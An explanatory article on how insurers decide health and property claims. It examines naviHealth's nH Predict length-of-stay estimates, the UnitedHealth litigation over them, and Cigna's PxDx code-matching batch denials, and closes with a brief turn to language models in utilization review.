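# Whose interests automated insurance claim adjudication serves

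## How an insurance claim is decided and who gains from the outcome

An insurance policy is a contract in which the insurer promises to pay for certain losses in return for a premium. Claim adjudication is deciding whether, and how much, the insurer pays. Nobody can foresee every illness or storm, so the contract describes losses in general words, and someone has to apply those words to a particular hospital stay or roof. Insurers long gave this work to clerks, nurses, doctors and adjusters. They now give part of it to software, which predicts how long a patient will need care, sorts claims for approval or refusal, and prices repairs. The company that chooses the software usually also pays the claims, or works for whoever does, so policyholders have reason to ask whether the software's output reflects the policy's terms or the payer's financial interests.

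### A health claim

Suppose a 58-year-old American has had a stroke, and his hospital doctors want to move him to a rehabilitation hospital. His coverage comes through a private employer, so it falls under ERISA, the 1974 federal law that governs most employer health plans. The plan covers inpatient rehabilitation only when it is medically necessary. NH HealthCost's *Preauthorization*, a page on New Hampshire's health-price website, defines medically necessary services as those that help prevent, stabilize, diagnose or treat an illness, injury or disease. Insurers' contracts usually add conditions, such as requiring that the care fit accepted medical practice and that no cheaper treatment would work as well. A plan can still exclude dental work or drugs that a patient medically needs.

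Words this general rarely settle a case, so insurers write or buy coverage criteria, which are detailed guidelines on matters such as how much daily therapy a patient must be able to tolerate. A reviewer applies the contract by comparing the patient's record with these criteria, a separate document that the patient never signed and has probably never seen.

A plan can apply its criteria before, during or after care. Prior authorization is approval that the plan requires from the insurer before care begins. Continued stay review takes place while the patient is in the facility and decides whether coverage continues. Review after treatment starts when the bill arrives and decides only who pays. Approval in advance "isn't a promise" to cover the cost, according to the *Preauthorization* entry on the federal government's consumer site.

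A federal regulation, eCFR's *Claims procedure*, sets the deadlines for employer plans. A plan must answer an urgent request within 72 hours, any other advance request within 15 days, and a bill for past care within 30 days. It may extend the two longer periods once, by 15 days. A separate rule covers care already under way. If a plan approved 20 days of rehabilitation and wants to stop after 12, that counts as a denial, and the plan must notify the patient early enough to appeal and get an answer before coverage ends. Letting coverage end after an approved seven days is not a denial, and the plan owes no notice that it is ending, according to the Department of Labor's *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation*. Any further days require a new request. A plan that approves care in short blocks therefore has more control over the length of a stay than one that approves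 the whole course, even if their policies have identical wording.

Health regulations call a denial an adverse determination. The Department of Labor interprets the term to include any payment below the full bill, even one that correctly subtracts the patient's copayment, so that the patient can challenge the calculation. The plan's notice must state the specific reasons for the decision, the plan provisions behind them and how to appeal. If the reviewer relied on an internal guideline, the plan must quote it in the notice or offer a free copy. The department applies this rule even to a guideline that an outside company wrote and treats as proprietary, but not to the data the company used to develop it.

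The patient then has 180 days to appeal within the plan. The reviewer cannot be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and must consider the claim afresh. If the denial rested on medical judgment, the reviewer must also consult a clinician trained in the relevant field who took no part in the original decision. The plan can require at most two such appeals before the patient may sue.

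Patients can usually get an outside review after appealing to the plan and before going to court. According to the government's *External Review* page, the patient has four months to request it, and the reviewer has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case. The insurer must accept the result. The review covers denials that involve medical judgment, treatments the insurer considers experimental, and coverage the insurer cancelled over allegedly false information in the application. A dispute only about what an exclusion means generally has to go to court, where the patient sues for the benefit under ERISA. Few claims go through every stage, since most patients never file the first appeal. If the plan approves the stay at any point, it pays the facility its share and the patient owes the deductible and coinsurance. The regulation sets deadlines for the decision but not for the payment.

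### A roof claim

Suppose hail hits a ten-year-old roof in Texas. The insurer must first establish whether a covered cause of loss did the damage. Homeowners policies commonly insure the building against all direct physical loss except for listed exclusions, which include wear and tear, deterioration and poor maintenance. (Belongings usually get narrower protection, against listed causes such as fire, theft and hail.) Disputes over roofs are therefore often about whether hail or age caused the damage, and an old roof may show signs of both.

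An adjuster may visit the property or only look at photographs, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Insurance companies must meet deadlines to respond to Texas claims* (2025). The company has 15 business days to acknowledge the claim and another 15 to decide once it has the information it needs. It can take 45 days if it explains the delay. The adjuster estimates the cost of repair, and the company bases its offer on that estimate, according to *Your Insurance Legal Rights as a Property Owner in Texas*, from the nonprofit United Policyholders. An insurer can therefore accept that hail did the damage and still underpay by leaving items off the estimate or pricing them too low.

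The payment also depends on whether the owner bought replacement cost or actual cash value coverage. Replacement cost coverage pays to repair or replace the damaged property with materials of like kind and quality. Actual cash value coverage subtracts depreciation, the value lost through age and wear. *What's the difference between replacement cost coverage and actual cash value coverage?* (2025), from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, uses the example of a house with $10,000 of damage. If that damage is to a roof halfway through a 20-year life and the deductible is $1,000, replacement cost coverage pays $9,000 and actual cash value coverage pays $4,000, assuming straight-line depreciation. Under replacement cost coverage, the insurer commonly pays only $4,000 at first and holds back the other $5,000 until the owner has finished the repair, so an owner who cannot afford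 to start may never collect it.

Each policy sets its own definitions of terms such as actual cash value and replacement cost. CSAA General Insurance Company's *Oklahoma Homeowners Policy* (2022) defines actual cash value as repair cost less depreciation for a building, but as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller for belongings. Its definition of replacement cost excludes the expense of meeting newer building codes. Software that applied one depreciation schedule to both buildings and belongings would misapply this policy.

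Once a Texas insurer tells the owner it has approved the claim, it must pay within five business days, according to the Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel, a state agency that represents consumers. An owner who disputes the result can ask for the claim file, which United Policyholders (2021) lists among the essential protections. Unlike health claims, these claims have no general system of binding outside review. Many policies instead offer appraisal, in which each side hires an appraiser, the appraisers pick an umpire, and any two of the three can set the amount. Appraisal determines the cost of the damage and generally leaves coverage disputes to a court. Policies typically allow 12 months to sue, though state law may extend that, according to United Policyholders' *Insurance Consumer Rights in Texas (2022)*.

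### Where the unpaid money goes

In a fully insured health plan, the insurer collects premiums and pays claims out of them, so a $10,000 denial leaves $10,000 more in its accounts. The Affordable Care Act limits how much of that money it can keep, as McGough, Ortaliza and Cox (2026) describe in *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*. Insurers must spend at least 80 percent of premiums on care and quality improvement in the individual and small-group markets, and 85 percent in the large-group market. If their three-year average falls short, they must rebate the difference to customers.

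Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and has an 80 percent floor on the share it spends on care. If it spends $78 million on care, it owes $2 million in rebates. Refusing another $1 million of claims raises the rebate to $3 million and adds nothing to profit. If it spends $90 million on care, the same refusal adds the full $1 million to profit. Denials therefore raise profit for insurers above the floor, at least in the short run, but not for those below it. In 2025 the average insurer was above the floor. McGough and colleagues put claims at 93 percent of premiums in the individual market, 87 percent for small groups and 91 percent for large ones, on a simpler measure that leaves out quality spending and taxes.

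Individual companies vary widely around those averages. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' *Medical loss ratio* shows 99 percent for its individual business in 2025. An insurer at that level is almost certainly losing money once it has paid its staff, so a denial reduces its loss instead of adding to a profit, but the incentive to deny is just as large. At the other end, Keller (2025), in *Federal rules force customer rebates for Missouri's biggest health insurer*, reported that a Centene subsidiary owed Missourians $87.5 million for spending too little on care. The floor also creates some incentive to approve claims. Because the insurer's permitted margin is a percentage of premiums, higher medical spending supports higher premiums and a larger margin in dollars, although competition on price pulls the other way.

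Most Americans with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays for care itself and typically hires an insurer to run the network and decide claims. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), by a health policy research organization, found 71 percent of covered workers in such plans. The spending floor does not apply to these plans, and a denial saves the employer money. The hired insurer has an indirect interest because it wants to keep the contract, and some contracts also pay it a share of what it saves. Smaller firms often buy a hybrid in which stop-loss insurance moves much of the risk, and much of the gain from a denial, back to an insurer.

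Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The US government pays them a fixed monthly sum for each member, which is higher for sicker members but does not rise when a member goes into a rehabilitation hospital. The plan pays for the stay and keeps the money if the stay does not happen. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that in 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 per stay in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital and $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility. At those prices, steering a patient from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing facility saves the plan about $8,000. The 85 percent spending floor also applies to these plans, which must return any shortfall to the government. Plans also have a reason to avoid being overruled by the independent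 reviewer who hears members' appeals, because those losses lower their star ratings, the government's quality scores.

A homeowners insurer keeps the money it does not pay out in claims, and no federal rule requires it to spend a minimum share of premiums on them. State regulators oversee its rates, and lower claim costs should eventually reduce customers' premiums, but a homeowner whose roof claim is denied bears the whole loss immediately.

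### Wrongful denials and wrongful payments

When an insurer pays a claim in error, other policyholders cover the cost through their premiums. A roofer who fakes hail damage raises his neighbors' premiums. The average family premium for employer coverage reached $28,303 in 2026, according to KFF, and workers paid $7,471 of it directly, so waste in a health plan comes partly out of its members' paychecks. Some of the care that insurers refuse would not have helped the patient, and some would have done harm. Insurers say they use prior authorization to screen out such care and hold down costs, and a sensible buyer of insurance would want someone to do both.

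An adjudicator can therefore make two kinds of error. A wrongful denial refuses payment for something that the policy, correctly read and applied to the facts, covers, and a wrongful payment pays for something it does not cover. For a given quality of evidence and judgment, stricter review reduces wrongful payments but increases wrongful denials. Only better information or better judgment reduces both. No one can tell from an insurer's savings whether its denials were correct, because denying a claim saves the same amount either way.

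A wrongful payment costs thousands of customers a little each, and the insurer has the records, staff and motive to detect it. A wrongful denial falls on one household, perhaps with a sick person in it, and tends to stay hidden unless that household appeals. An insurer that adjusts its process based on the errors it can see will therefore drift toward denial, even if no one intends it.

The useful measure of claim decisions is contractual fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the policy and the law governing it entitle the policyholder to. A Department of Labor regulation already requires employer plans to have safeguards to ensure and verify that decisions follow the plan documents and treat similar claimants consistently. The department mentions periodic audits as one possible method but leaves the choice to the plan.

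### Good faith and unclear wording

Ordinary contract law does little to deter an insurer from refusing a valid claim if the worst outcome is having to pay it later. Many states therefore impose a duty of good faith and fair dealing on insurers, which the Texas Supreme Court recognized in *Arnold v. National County Mutual Fire Insurance* (1987). According to Louis Law Group's *Houston Guide to Texas Property Insurance Law*, a law firm's summary, an insurer may owe damages beyond the policy amount, including punitive damages, if it denies a claim without a reasonable basis, fails to investigate properly or deliberately delays payment. An insurer that investigates and reaches a reasonable but mistaken conclusion generally has not acted in bad faith and owes only the benefit.

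Most states have also adopted a model act on unfair claim practices. It prohibits 14 practices, including knowingly misrepresenting policy provisions and failing to explain a denial promptly and accurately (Claims Journal, 2011). States differ on whether policyholders can sue under the act or must leave enforcement to the regulator. Members of employer plans mostly cannot use state bad-faith law because ERISA preempts, or overrides, it. They rely instead on ERISA's requirement that anyone who exercises discretion over claims act solely in the interest of the plan's members.

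The last rule is that courts read ambiguous wording against the insurer, because insurers draft policies and customers take them as written. Suppose a policy excludes "cosmetic" roof damage without defining the word, and hail dents metal panels in a way that may shorten their life. If both sides' readings are reasonable, the owner's prevails. But wording is not ambiguous merely because the parties disagree about it, and some courts apply the rule only after other evidence of meaning has failed to settle the question. In employer plans that give the administrator discretion to interpret the terms, courts generally uphold any reasonable interpretation the administrator makes, an approach that goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989).

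Where the rule does apply, software that consistently follows the insurer's own reading of an unclear clause can still wrongly deny claims, because the policyholder was entitled to the other reading.

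## Predicting how long a patient should stay: nH Predict

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists treat people who no longer need a hospital but cannot yet manage at home. It does not read or interpret the patient's policy. Its maker, naviHealth, manages post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, for Medicare Advantage insurers, and naviHealth's staff decide whether coverage begins and when it ends. Some former employees say the estimate in effect set the day on which the insurer stopped paying. The company says the estimate only helps staff and families plan.

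### Owners and customers

Casey Ross and Bob Herman traced naviHealth's history in a 2023 investigation for the health news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under George W. Bush, bought a small analytics firm for $6 million because he liked its algorithm, and renamed it naviHealth. The company offered to manage the care of an insurer's members for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, in return for a share of the savings. Cardinal Health bought it for $410 million in 2015, and a private equity firm paid $1.3 billion in 2018.

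UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. Its plans had used naviHealth since July 2019. naviHealth is now part of UnitedHealth's Optum division and does business as Home & Community.

naviHealth's customers have included UnitedHealth's competitors. The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that Humana has contracted with naviHealth since 2017. Ross and Herman estimated that, with several regional insurers included, naviHealth's work could affect more than 15 million people, about half of everyone in Medicare Advantage at the time. nH Predict did not necessarily play a part in every denial these people received, and the Senate staff could not determine how far Humana used predictive technology to refuse care.

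### What goes in and what comes out

A naviHealth employee enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers questions about what the patient can do. One employee showed Ross and Herman some of these questions, including how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether he can read a newspaper and how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The software holds 269 such questions but needs answers to only 20 to 25, because it selects each one based on earlier answers. If the patient cannot stand, for example, a question about stairs adds little. MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018) describes the resulting scores for basic mobility, daily activity and applied cognition, which covers memory and communication.

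The software then looks for similar patients in naviHealth's records, which numbered 4 million in 2018 and 6 million by 2023. *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?*, a white paper by a naviHealth director (Leibensberger, 2019), gives the most detail on the matching. (PDPM is Medicare's payment system for nursing facilities.) naviHealth matched patients on their function score at admission, a ranking of how serious their other illnesses were, and which of 17 groups the condition that brought them in belonged to.

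The report that comes out runs to about six pages. It estimates:

- the length of the stay
- the hours of therapy per day
- the gain in function the patient can expect
- where similar patients went afterward
- how much help the patient will need from caregivers
- the risk of a return to the hospital

The first of these numbers depends heavily on which past patients are used for comparison. Leibensberger writes that naviHealth drew its comparison set, which it called "Best Practice", from the nursing facilities that performed best on efficiency and on patients' function. A stay estimated this way is closer to a target than a forecast, since it reflects how long similar patients stayed in facilities that got good results quickly.

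One argument for building it like that is that nursing facilities had long earned more by keeping patients longer and billing for more therapy, so an average over all of them would include days that patients did not need. Leibensberger reports that average stays at one health plan in the Northeast fell from 18.7 days to 14.1, and from 29 percent above target to 3 percent below it. Hospital readmissions also fell by 3 percent, and more patients went home. But these are naviHealth's own figures, and one cannot tell from averages whether particular patients lost coverage while they still qualified for it. Leibensberger called it a gross misinterpretation to treat 14.1 days as right for everyone.

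Outsiders cannot check the current version. In 2023, naviHealth told Ross and Herman that its database included other Medicare Advantage members, but it would not describe the contents further. It also could not point to a peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

### From the estimate to a notice

Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, described the workflow in a sworn declaration. It accompanies UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, which the company filed in February 2026 in a lawsuit that patients and their families brought over the tool.

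When a hospital asks to send a patient to a skilled nursing facility, a nurse or therapist at naviHealth reviews the request and may approve it but not deny it. If the reviewer cannot establish that the patient qualifies, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who works for naviHealth. From 2019 until May 2023, the reviewer also ran an nH Predict report when referring a case.

After the patient is admitted, a care coordinator, also a nurse or therapist, follows the stay. The coordinator uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing whether coverage should continue, though Druga says the coordinator sets the schedule by clinical judgment. naviHealth's guide for facilities, *Clinical Documentation Submission Requirements* (2022), tells them that the coordinator will give them a next review date for weekly updates. When that date arrives, the coordinator collects the facility's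 records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director.

If a medical director finds that the patient no longer qualifies, the director issues a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which the facility gives to the patient. The patient can appeal to an outside contractor that hears these disputes for Medicare. Only patients who appeal receive the detailed explanation of why coverage is ending. About 1,960 naviHealth staff can refer cases, and the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors decide them, or roughly one physician for every 16 staff.

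Even on this account, the estimate has some influence because it helps determine when someone asks whether the patient still qualifies. If the software estimates 14 days instead of 24, the coordinator may ask ten days sooner. Weekly reviews would reduce this effect, since someone would look at the case each week whatever the estimate.

Patients may not know that an estimate exists. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, told Ross and Herman that she often found the report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth says its staff routinely share the findings with doctors and patients, even if not the report itself.

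### What Medicare's test asks

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. Medicare Advantage plans must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers, so the same test applies to them.

A patient who needs a physical therapist twice a week does not meet the test, because the need is not daily. A patient whose daily treatment a visiting nurse could manage at home does not meet it either. Intravenous medication and tube feeding that supplies enough of the patient's calories both count as skilled care. Medicare also covers skilled care that keeps a condition from getting worse, so the patient does not have to be improving. Traditional Medicare pays for up to 100 days, but only while the patient still meets the test.

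The test concerns one person's needs on a particular day, but nH Predict bases its estimate on how long other people stayed. Those people left for many reasons besides recovery. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that a stay also depends on family help, the layout of the home and what the patient can afford. Some patients leave because their insurer stops paying. If naviHealth's database contains such stays, earlier denials shorten the estimates for later patients, whether or not those denials were correct.

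A naviHealth training document shows how staff could confuse the two questions. If a nurse at the facility argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the document told naviHealth's staff to reply, in part, that the projections came from a comparison with similar patients nationwide, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A company spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence from the facility. The question is fair if a good answer changes the decision. But the law does not presume that a patient resembles the group. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal court held that nursing home patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that Medicare's contractors may not deny claims under blanket rules that have no basis in law.

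### A correct median and a wrong denial

Suppose ten past patients looked alike on admission and needed 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 26, 34 and 41 days of care. Suppose also, generously, that each left on the day they stopped meeting Medicare's test. Half needed 16 days or fewer and half needed 18 or more, so the median is 17 days. No other single estimate for all ten gives a smaller total error.

Suppose ten new patients arrive with the same range of needs, and the insurer stops paying after day 17. Five patients have already gone home by then. The other five lose 1, 4, 9, 17 and 24 days. The plan owed 200 days of care and paid for 145, and all 55 days it saved were wrongly denied. Using the average of 20 days instead would still cut off four patients and deny them 42 days of care.

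The woman who needs 34 days is 83, lives alone and has a broken hip. On admission, nothing set her apart from the others. On day 13 her wound becomes infected, and her doctor orders three weeks of intravenous antibiotics, which nobody can safely give her at home. On day 17 she plainly meets Medicare's test, and she will keep meeting it for another 17 days. The estimate is still right about the group but wrong about her, because the software produced it before the infection. A reviewer who reads her chart will extend her coverage, while one who takes the estimate as evidence that she has recovered will end it.

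The estimate can also be wrong in the patient's favor. A patient who needs only eight days might stay until day 17 because the report gave that date, and the plan would wrongly pay for nine unnecessary days.

LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told Senate investigators about a case much like the woman's. The software estimated a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days longer, and the plan did not cover all of the extra days. Nursing homes earn more from longer stays, so LeadingAge has an interest in such cases. An attorney at the Medicare Rights Center, a group that helps patients with coverage, cautioned that nobody can tell whether denials like these broke the law without knowing the details of each case. For example, a patient who could get the infusions at home might not have qualified for coverage.

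### Two accounts of who decides

Ross and Herman relied on internal documents and messages, court records, and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous. The patients' lawyers make overlapping claims in the lawsuit, most recently in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026). UnitedHealth denies the central allegation.

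| Point in dispute | Ross and Herman; Riebel and colleagues | UnitedHealth Group |
|---|---|---|
| Ending coverage during a stay | Physicians deferred to the estimate even when care coordinators wanted more days | Only physicians deny coverage; they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the tool |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility | Staff used the tool to screen requests until the summer of 2023 | Reviewers stopped running reports in May 2023; physicians never relied on them to deny care |
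| Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals | The plaintiffs do not accept that the company confined the tool to nursing facilities | The company does not use the tool for these hospitals, and the model contains only nursing facility data |
| Staff who depart from the estimate | Managers questioned and disciplined them, and in 2023 set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the estimate | The company says it does not push staff to use the tool to deny care |

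The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, is the most direct evidence for the patients' account. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. At the time she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help, and a judge later found that the insurer owed her more than three weeks of care. At least one physician, then, treated the estimate as a reason to deny. But this happened in June 2019 under a different insurer, Security Health Plan, before naviHealth worked for UnitedHealth, so it does not prove what physicians did with UnitedHealth's members.

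Internal messages from 2021 link the allegation more closely to the current owner. naviHealth staff complained that physicians were cutting off coverage for patients whom staff had marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics when the software estimated that they could go home. A supervisor conceded that one physician was not necessarily reading everything the staff wrote. The messages suggest that some reviews were careless, but they do not establish that the estimate caused the denials, since a physician in a hurry might have denied those cases without the software.

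In other cases, the discharge date changed. In 2022 naviHealth told Gloria Bent that her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, would be discharged on July 4. The company dropped that date and issued its first denial on July 23. She won two appeals and lost the third, and he was back in the hospital the day after he came home.

UnitedHealth's account is strongest on the formal rule, since Druga swore that only physicians deny coverage. It is weaker on whether nH Predict's estimate influenced those physicians. The company's lawyers wrote that medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and cited a paragraph of Druga's declaration. But that paragraph describes only the practice of running a report whenever a reviewer referred a case, which ended in May 2023, and not what the physicians did with the reports.

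nH Predict's data came only from nursing facilities, but the tool may also have affected requests for rehabilitation hospitals. A January 2022 presentation that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained shows a care coordinator completing nH Predict while a patient is still in the hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterward. The tool affected those requests if "placement" meant choosing between a nursing facility and a rehabilitation hospital, but the word may have meant only whether the patient needed a nursing facility at all.

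The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. His lawyers allege that his medical providers found further care necessary and that UnitedHealth ended his coverage after about 19 days. The length of his stay doesn't show how UnitedHealth made that decision. A physician might have studied his records and decided that he no longer needed daily skilled care, or might have adopted the software's date. His evidence of coverage, the document that sets out what the plan promises, stated that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions, and the surviving claims rest on promises of that kind.

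### Records that could settle the dispute

The useful records in Lokken's case are his nH Predict report, the facility's notes from his last covered week and the medical director's reasons for ending coverage. UnitedHealth has given the plaintiffs' lawyers the claim files of the patients named in the suit. Lokken's case supports the plaintiffs if the notes show that he still needed daily skilled care and the director's reasons are based on the nH Predict estimate, but it supports UnitedHealth if the director cited specific findings that he no longer needed that care.

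A few files cannot establish a company-wide practice. UnitedHealth Group offered the records of a random sample of affected members and said in February 2026 that the plaintiffs had not replied. The sample could be very informative if it included the estimates, the review dates, the coordinators' recommendations and the physicians' notes. An analyst could compare patients who were in similar condition on the review date but had received different estimates. If physicians ignored the estimates, patients with shorter and longer ones should have lost coverage at similar rates. Many denials near the estimated date would not be enough to show that physicians relied on the estimate, because coordinators used it to schedule the reviews.

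Cases where a coordinator recommended more days than the software estimated would be especially revealing, as would any records the company kept of whether the physician opened the nH Predict report before deciding.

The two sides are still disputing documents about how naviHealth managed its staff. UnitedHealth agreed to produce the criteria for evaluating medical directors but not those for care coordinators, arguing that coordinators cannot deny coverage. But coordinators choose which cases the physicians see. If coordinators' evaluations depended on matching the estimate, the software could affect coverage without any physician consulting it. Riebel and colleagues have therefore asked for those evaluations and for disciplinary records.

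They also want the documents that UnitedHealth gave the Senate and any review of nH Predict by the company's Artificial Intelligence Review Board. They say UnitedHealth first answered that no "Responsible AI Board" existed, then later acknowledged the board under its actual name. The company objects to all these requests as irrelevant to a contract claim, and it has refused to hand over the tool's data, rules and source code.

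The code and data would show what the estimate measures, including whether it is a median or an average, which facilities supplied the comparison patients, and how the software treats stays that ended because an insurer stopped paying. They would not show who made the decisions.

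## Deciding health claims in bulk with matching rules and language models

Physicians who end nursing home stays have the patient's records, but at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, physicians have signed denials of small medical bills in batches after software called PxDx compared the codes on each bill. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in March 2023, using internal Cigna records and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous. Insurers are now adding language models, software trained on large amounts of text that can read and write prose and can search the medical records that PxDx does not use.

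### How PxDx works

A medical bill carries a code for the procedure and one or more codes for the diagnosis behind it. Cigna keeps a list of common tests and treatments and, for each one, the diagnoses for which it considers the procedure medically necessary. (PxDx is shorthand for "procedure to diagnosis.") A claim goes through these steps:

1. The patient has the test, and the doctor or laboratory bills Cigna.
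2. The software checks whether the diagnosis code on the bill is on the list for that procedure.
3. If it is, Cigna pays without anyone looking at the claim.
4. If it is not, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to one of Cigna's medical directors.
5. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically, and the patient gets a letter with that physician's name on it.

One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing a batch of 50 denials took about 10 seconds. According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three medical directors together signed more than 264,000 denials in the first two months of that year. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the class action *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*,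 Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, led the team that developed the system. He told ProPublica that small claims used to cost more to review than to pay. A conventional denial went through data entry, a nurse and a medical director, which former executives estimated cost a few hundred dollars. Spending five minutes on each of those 300,000 claims would have required more than 70 Cigna doctors working full time.

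In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for an autonomic nervous system test that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Company officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. No insurer would spend a few hundred dollars on staff time to save $135, but it might well deny a claim if that took only a click. The officials acknowledged that the denials would create "a negative customer experience," but Cigna added the test anyway. In another document, the company estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

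Those savings may have been proper. Muney said the system was meant to stop payment for unneeded or harmful care, and some of the 17,800 tests probably were unneeded, though the savings estimate cannot show how many.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) described PxDx in a press release as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm." In its answer to the class action complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary and therefore covered. A fixed rule that turns a pair of codes into a result is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although it involves no machine learning. The admission matters more than the label because the plan calls for a physician to decide medical necessity.

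Cigna also states, on a page of "key facts," that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it reviews claims after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that it pays 94 percent of the claims automatically. That percentage is compatible with ProPublica's numbers. If the other 6 percent came to 300,000 denials, the software screened about 5 million claims in those two months.

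A denial after treatment leaves someone with an unpaid bill. Cigna says doctors in its network should not pass the bill on to the patient, so they absorb the cost, while doctors outside the network may send it to the patient. Cigna also says it does not profit from denials because the savings go to its clients. That is true of self-funded plans, but not of plans that Cigna insures. Muney was certain that PxDx had helped Cigna's profits.

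The most important disagreement is about what the physician does. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that, according to Cigna, a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, with no more than 50 sent at a time. Muney told ProPublica that neither doctors nor nurses review these claims. In the 2025 scheduling report, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even by that account, the physician sees roughly the same information the software has already compared. A conscientious physician who spent an hour on a claim would usually reach the same answer as one who spent a second, because the missing information is in the patient's chart.

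### A valid claim with a missing code

Cigna's (2024) motion to dismiss the lawsuit relied partly on Muney's remark that PxDx identifies claims the company "had a right to deny." The remark is correct only if a mismatch between codes means the plan does not cover the test.

Suppose a 45-year-old woman has Crohn's disease, a bowel condition that can keep the body from absorbing vitamin D. She feels exhausted, and her doctor orders a vitamin D blood test, procedure code 82306. Cigna's *Vitamin D Testing* (2026), a coverage policy that took effect in June 2026, covers this test for a list of diagnosis codes that includes every Crohn's code, from K50.00 to K50.919. It marks "All other codes" as not covered.

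The clinic's clerk enters only the reason for the visit, fatigue, which has the code R53.83. The laboratory bills Cigna for a vitamin D test, code 82306, with R53.83, and the software finds no match. A medical director who compares the bill with the policy also finds no match and signs a letter stating that the test was not medically necessary. But the plan covers the test because the patient has Crohn's disease. Her chart shows the diagnosis, and Cigna's own files may too if the company has been paying for her treatment.

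If the laboratory resubmits the bill with K50.90, a code for Crohn's disease, Cigna pays automatically. Cigna points out that its denial letter to the physician explains this option. Someone still has to notice the letter, ask the clinic for the right code and send a new bill, and the price of the test may be too low to justify that work.

Cigna could reasonably argue that a bill without an accepted code is incomplete and that the plan owes nothing until the provider completes it. The policy warns that Cigna will deny such claims. But if the bill is incomplete, the accurate response would be to ask for the missing diagnosis. Denying the test as not medically necessary is a judgment about the patient, and in this case it is false. The policy also states that each request "should be reviewed on its own merits" and that the member's plan document overrides the policy.

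Insurers can deny valid claims even when no one has made a clerical mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 vitamin D test in 2021 that confirmed a deficiency. Cigna denied the claim through PxDx. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not document an earlier deficiency, which they could hardly have done without an earlier test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Reporters chose this case because it is striking, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. But it shows that an appeal can repeat the original mistake if the second reviewer applies the same list to a fuller record.

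Matching also leads insurers to pay for some tests that the policy does not cover. The accepted codes for vitamin D testing include Z79.899, for long-term use of medication. The written criteria refer to drugs associated with vitamin D deficiency, such as antiseizure medicines, but the code could also apply to someone taking a daily pill for cholesterol. The outcome can therefore depend on how well a clinic handles its billing, because a clinic that routinely adds the code will pass the match even when a clinic with sicker patients fails through careless coding.

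In 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked Cigna how many claims it had denied through PxDx and how often patients appealed those denials and won, according to ProPublica. Those figures would help, but they would miss most of the errors because so few people appeal.

### Language models that read the record

Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) summarize their January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, "The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review," in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*. Utilization review is how an insurer decides whether to pay for care that a doctor recommends. The four Stanford researchers drew on earlier studies, the products that vendors advertise and their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford's hospitals.

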